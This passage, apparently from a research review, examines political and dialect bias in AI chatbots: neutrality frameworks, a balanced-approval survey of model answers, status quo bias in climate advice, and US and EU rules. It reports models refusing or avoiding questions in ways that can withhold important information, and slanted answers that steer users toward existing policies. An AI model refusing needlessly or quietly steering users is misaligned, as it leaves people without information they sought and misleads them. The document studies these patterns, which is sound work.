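Another method, activation steering, adds a pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it writes, to push its output in a chosen direction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models would continue a text in the dialect in which it began. All six preferred standard English on average. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Activation steering shifted this preference more than prompting or extra training did.

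This method might change how a model writes without changing whom it recommends for a job, because a preference for standard English is different from a bias against people who write differently. Some users may also prefer a reply in standard English, or find a chatbot's imitation of their dialect insulting. The case for steering is clearer for a writing assistant, because a user who asks it to continue a text in African American English has already chosen the dialect.

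## Attempts to define and require political neutrality

Researchers testing for dialect prejudice can expect an unbiased model to judge a speaker the same way in either dialect, but people don't agree on what an unbiased answer about abortion or gun control would be. The US government still requires the models it buys to be ideologically neutral, and AI companies tune their models to do well on tests of neutrality, so someone has to define neutrality.

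### Why no answer is completely neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. A moderate answer is still a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, because a chatbot that won't discuss a dispute may favour whoever is already winning, just as a country that stays out of a war between a strong neighbour and a weak one often helps the strong one. Even presenting several views politely promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

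Neutrality is also hard to verify. Nobody can predict all the consequences of an answer, and outsiders cannot observe a developer's intentions. A model's training text and the people who rate its answers have their own slants. Because models generate text partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

Perfect neutrality is too high a standard, but people can still judge which of two AI answers is more balanced. Suppose one answer on gun control gives three arguments for stricter laws and none against, while another gives the best argument from each side. Nearly everyone would choose the second, even if nobody can say exactly where the midpoint is. If people on opposite sides can recognise the fairer answer, researchers can ask them to rate answers, and a company cannot defend a lopsided model by pointing out that perfect neutrality is impossible.

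Fisher and colleagues accept most of this. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and look for ways to get closer to it.

### Eight approximations

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" describes eight techniques at three levels. The output level concerns a single answer, the system level one model's behaviour across many answers, and the ecosystem level all the models people can use.

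| Level | Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | It may withhold important information, such as what rights a minority has |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | The facts it picks can sound like a recommendation |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
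| Output | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The answer can still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It ignores what individual users need |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | It may reinforce them |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's slants | The slants remain |
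| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Most models have leaned the same way |

It is hard for a model to take no position, even when it avoids the question. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools, a model could reply that the current share is 30 percent. That answer takes no side, but the user may read it as approval of the current share.

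Some of the techniques also conflict with each other. A uniformly neutral model gives a Democrat and a Republican the same answer, while a reflectively neutral one gives each the answer they would like. ChatGPT's memory moved election answers slightly towards the user's own party, which made the chatbot less uniformly neutral but more reflectively neutral.

Fisher and colleagues propose making systems more transparent with a "political nutrition label." It would list a model's leanings on, for example, economic and social questions, and likely sources of those leanings, such as its training data and the people who rated its answers. Each country would need its own label, and they leave open who should write it. They also cite evidence that models can influence people who know the models are slanted, so a label may help users choose a model but may not protect them from its influence.

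### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for neutrality based on its purpose. Mediators in a conflict stay neutral so that both sides will keep trusting them. By analogy, an AI answer on a contested issue is neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally, and if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

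Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the two sides' average approval of an answer *y*, from 0 to 1. The most neutral answer is:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here *P* is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if it scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Among the unbeaten answers, the formula selects the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. Stray and colleagues call this "maximum equal approval".

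Suppose answer A on gun control scores 0.80 with supporters of stricter laws and 0.50 with opponents, while answer B scores 0.66 and 0.64. Both average 0.65, and both are on the frontier because neither scores higher than the other with both groups. B is more neutral because the gap between its scores is 0.02, compared with 0.30 for A. A refusal that scores 0.40 with both groups has no gap, but B scores higher with each group, so the refusal is not on the frontier and cannot count as the most neutral answer.

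The formula can also give a questionable result. If one answer scores 0.90 and 0.70 and another scores 0.69 and 0.71, it picks the second, although the first pleases one side far more and the other only slightly less. A rule that maximised the approval of the less satisfied side would pick the first. Stray and colleagues show that such rules agree in theory, when the range of answers is continuous. They can disagree when there are only a few real answers, though in this study the choice of rule made little difference.

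### What 7,434 Americans approved of

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values and used one survey question on each, such as whether abortion should be legal, to divide people into two sides. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly worded for or against. Five models answered all 200 questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

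Each participant gave their position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored the replies from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 for the middle of the scale. The table shows the average scores.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the most neutral |
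|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 5% | 0% |

Balanced answers did best overall. Conservatives rated answers that argued their own side 0.74 and liberals rated theirs 0.75, and each group rated balanced answers only about 0.06 lower. That surprisingly small gap matters commercially, because a company might expect users to abandon a chatbot that doesn't take their side.

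The loss was larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The models' default answers also received less approval when the user's question was politically charged, so a test with only neutral questions probably makes models look better than they are in use.

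Stray and colleagues call the approval high, which is generous. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to the middle of the scale than to "agree", which is 0.75. The paper reports 208,152 ratings, but the sample is effectively smaller because each participant rated seven similar statements about every answer. Each type of answer on each issue got about 186 readings, split between the two sides, so small gaps on a single issue could be due to chance.

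The study shows that instructions can greatly change a model's political lean. GPT-5.4 had the largest liberal lean of the five models by default, but almost none when the researchers told it to present both sides. They gave only GPT-5.4 this instruction, so the study does not show which company's model is best at balance.

### How the definition changes the result

Grok's default answers had the smallest average gap of the five models, so a test that measured only the gap would rank Grok as the most neutral. By the standard of maximum equal approval, Grok came last or joint last, because on nearly every issue some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. GPT-5.4 leaned furthest, but its default answers were on the frontier more often than any other model's.

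Grok's small gap is also an average of opposite leans. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Someone who asked about only one of these issues would still get an answer that leaned one way.

Other tests define neutrality differently. Stray and colleagues describe a 2025 user study by Westwood and colleagues that asked people whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. A refusal could do well on that test because it favours neither party, but it would probably win little approval. Another measure, OvertonScore, gives an answer credit for each widely held view it includes. Adding a view can only raise that score, but it may lower approval among people who dislike the view or the extra length.

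OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in autumn 2025. OpenAI examines how a model responds to political questions worded with different slants, while Anthropic compares a model's responses to matched requests from the left and the right. Both companies use language models to judge the responses. Stray and colleagues object that the companies cover only the American liberal–conservative divide, do not ask people what they think of the answers, and do not rigorously define words such as "balance" and "bias".

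Like other matched comparisons, Anthropic's test doesn't need an agreed ideal answer, but it measures whether a model treats users equally, not whether each answer is balanced. A model that wrote an equally passionate essay for whoever asked would treat users on opposing sides alike but give each a one-sided text. That may be what someone who asks for a campaign speech wants, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to understand the issue. So a high score from a company does not contradict the liberal lean that Stray and colleagues found, because the two tests measure different things.

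People's ratings of political neutrality are themselves biased. Strong partisans tend to see even-handed news coverage as slanted against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Collecting ratings from both sides helps because their errors partly cancel out.

### When the facts favour one side

Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to support a carbon tax, and deliberately left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. People's approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true. Suppose a plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism scores 0.9 with most people and 0.2 with vaccine sceptics, while a vague answer scores 0.5 with both. Both answers are on the frontier, but the formula selects the vague one.

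They expect this to be less of a problem in practice, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy. They have not tested this. They also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, including values about which sources deserve trust. That is true of many disputes, but an answer can still treat the facts and the values differently. For example, it could state as fact that people are warming the climate, and then give the best arguments for and against a carbon tax.

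An answer could also win equal approval while omitting important evidence. Opponents of a policy will notice if an answer leaves out their favourite argument, but neither side will notice if it leaves out a fact that they don't know.

A model can also present two sides too often. Fisher and colleagues tested models on 48 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should endorse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in 16.7 percent. GPT-4o endorsed the rights directly in 64.6 percent. Treating Claude's answers as a fault depends on the researchers' judgement that these rights are not in dispute, and some governments would disagree.

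They also point out that the quality of information may differ between political camps. Drawing equally on both sides could then make a model less accurate, as with the news sources in Grokipedia and Wikipedia.

### Positions left out of a two-sided comparison

Dividing people into two sides is also a choice. The abortion question put people who wanted abortion legal in all or most cases on one side and people who wanted it illegal in all or most cases on the other. Someone who would allow it only early in pregnancy has to choose a side, and an answer can count as balanced without mentioning that position.

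Choosing the sides separately for each issue is still better than using a single left–right scale. In the study, people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall, so a test that sorts people by party would misplace many of them.

Stray and colleagues suggest a way to include more than two positions. A program would group the public's opinions into *k* positions, so that any like-minded group with at least 1/*k* of the population gets one. With four positions, a group needs a quarter of the population to be guaranteed one; ten positions would lower that to a tenth, but few users want to read ten viewpoints. The rule includes a position if enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. The result also depends on whose opinions the researchers collect. All the participants in this study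 were in the United States, so an answer about deportation did not have to satisfy anyone in the countries that receive deported people.

The two sides get equal weight even if one is much larger. Critics of this kind of equality say that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight helps the smaller side, which often has less power, and that people seldom agree on who has more power. But the smaller side does not always have less power. On taxing the wealthy, for example, the smaller side could easily have more money.

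### A preference for existing policies

A chatbot can also favour whatever is already in place, and this bias need not be left-wing or right-wing. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications* (2026), tests for it. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models' advice was to go ahead with a plan 70 percent of the time when it was already in place and 34 percent when it was new.

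ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a pair of prompts given to one chatbot. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the chatbot advises keeping it.

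The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios by combining four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and described each plan once as new and once as existing. Six chatbots each answered all 4,800 prompts. A model judge sorted the 28,800 answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

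ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The percentages alone give a smaller ratio:

$$\frac{0.70 / 0.30}{0.34 / 0.66} \approx 4.5$$

The larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares the two versions within each scenario. Both figures reflect the same result, in which the chatbots approved existing plans about twice as often.

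Some of this caution may be reasonable. Repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own, and an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny. But both versions of the prompts gave the same trade-off, and a model whose answers reflected such drawbacks without mentioning them would still be steering the user.

A tendency to answer "no" could also explain part of the result. In the turbine example, the chatbot said no both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study in which models leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, but not people's. The models also showed a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Asking "Should we keep this policy?" as well as "Should we repeal it?" would separate a tendency to say "no" from a preference for leaving things as they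 are.

The University of Waterloo presents the result as bad news for the climate, because so much of what exists today produces high emissions. The turbine example is less clear, because refusing to introduce the pause preserved more of the emissions savings, but refusing to repeal it preserved less. The evidence on everyday advice is mixed. Models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people buy them. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

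Most of the political tests above would miss this habit, because a chatbot that defends whatever law is in force will seem liberal in one country and conservative in another, and the two can cancel out in an average. The result also supports Fisher and colleagues' claim that inaction is not neutral, since a user who gets cautious advice on every proposal ends up with existing policies.

### The US order on "woke AI"

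President Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025 that applies to large language models bought by federal agencies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) warns that ideological biases in a model can distort the quality and accuracy of its output. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that agencies should buy only models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

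Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The word "intentionally" excludes much of the bias researchers have found, because a model can learn a slant from copied government scripts, a quality filter or raters' preferences without anyone intending it. Even the line in Grok's instructions that produced a pro-life slant did not mention abortion.

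The order's title mentions only one kind of slant, and Axios quotes Trump attacking "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A ban on partisan judgments would also cover a conservative slant, but a company that wants federal contracts may reasonably worry more about seeming too liberal. The two principles can also conflict, because when the evidence supports one party's claims, a truthful answer will look partisan to the other.

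The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on December 11, 2025. The guidance says models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, which must include a way for staff to report answers that break the principles.

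The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and only requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a model. The guidance also exempts military national security systems, models that agencies get under free open-source licences, and models that contractors use only for incidental office work. Apparently, a vendor can comply without passing a particular neutrality test. The disclosure requirement resembles Fisher and colleagues' system transparency, except that the information goes to the agency and not necessarily to the public.

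Agencies have begun to apply the guidance. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a May 2026 letter, implements it within the department. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has moved more slowly. It postponed an AI clause after companies asked for more time, and GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the advance notice of GSA's June 2026 contract update did not list the clause.

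GSA's revised terms were still a draft in August 2026, when four civil society groups asked the agency to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, which they called ill-defined. One of the four, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), says the draft had improved in other ways, such as dropping a rule that would have made AI systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". The OMB guidance will lapse on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

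The groups object that staff who report "biased" answers will each apply their own baseline, and a vendor cannot know in advance which one will count. An agency could avoid this problem by publishing the test it uses, including the questions, the judges and the size of gap it accepts. People would still dispute the choice of test, but they would be arguing about something specific.

### What EU law covers

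The European Union has no general rule that AI systems must be politically neutral. It regulates risks instead. Tsirtsis and colleagues found slant in edited posts and in Grok's explanations, and they argue that the EU's two main laws on the subject, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, largely do not cover this kind of slant.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, although Tsirtsis and colleagues call it "not yet in force". Its duties apply in stages, and those for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These providers must document how they trained and tested a model and describe its capabilities and limits. Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether providers must also test for a tendency to push texts in one direction, or tell anyone about it.

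Providers of the largest models, trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues think a slanted edit is unlikely to qualify as one, because the act gives examples such as illegal, false or discriminatory content. But the act's introductory text also mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" with risks to communities or societies, which a regulator could read more broadly.

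Stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. A tool for improving posts does not have that purpose, even if it has that effect. Another rule requires disclosure of some AI-generated content, but for text it covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. It would usually not cover ordinary posts. Even if it did, a label saying that AI helped write a post would not tell readers which way the AI had slanted it.

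The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These large platforms must look for systemic risks and reduce them, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The listed risks include harm to civic discourse and elections. A statement does not have to be false to fall under that wording, so the Act seems the more promising route for dealing with subtle bias. But Tsirtsis and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet shown that slanted edits on a real platform change public debate or votes, and they doubt that judges would treat such edits as a systemic risk without that evidence.

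They also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules against large American companies, which oppose those rules, and cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. The EU did fine X €120 million in 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act. To measure how far AI editing shifts what people read, researchers would need access to platforms' records of posts before and after the edits.
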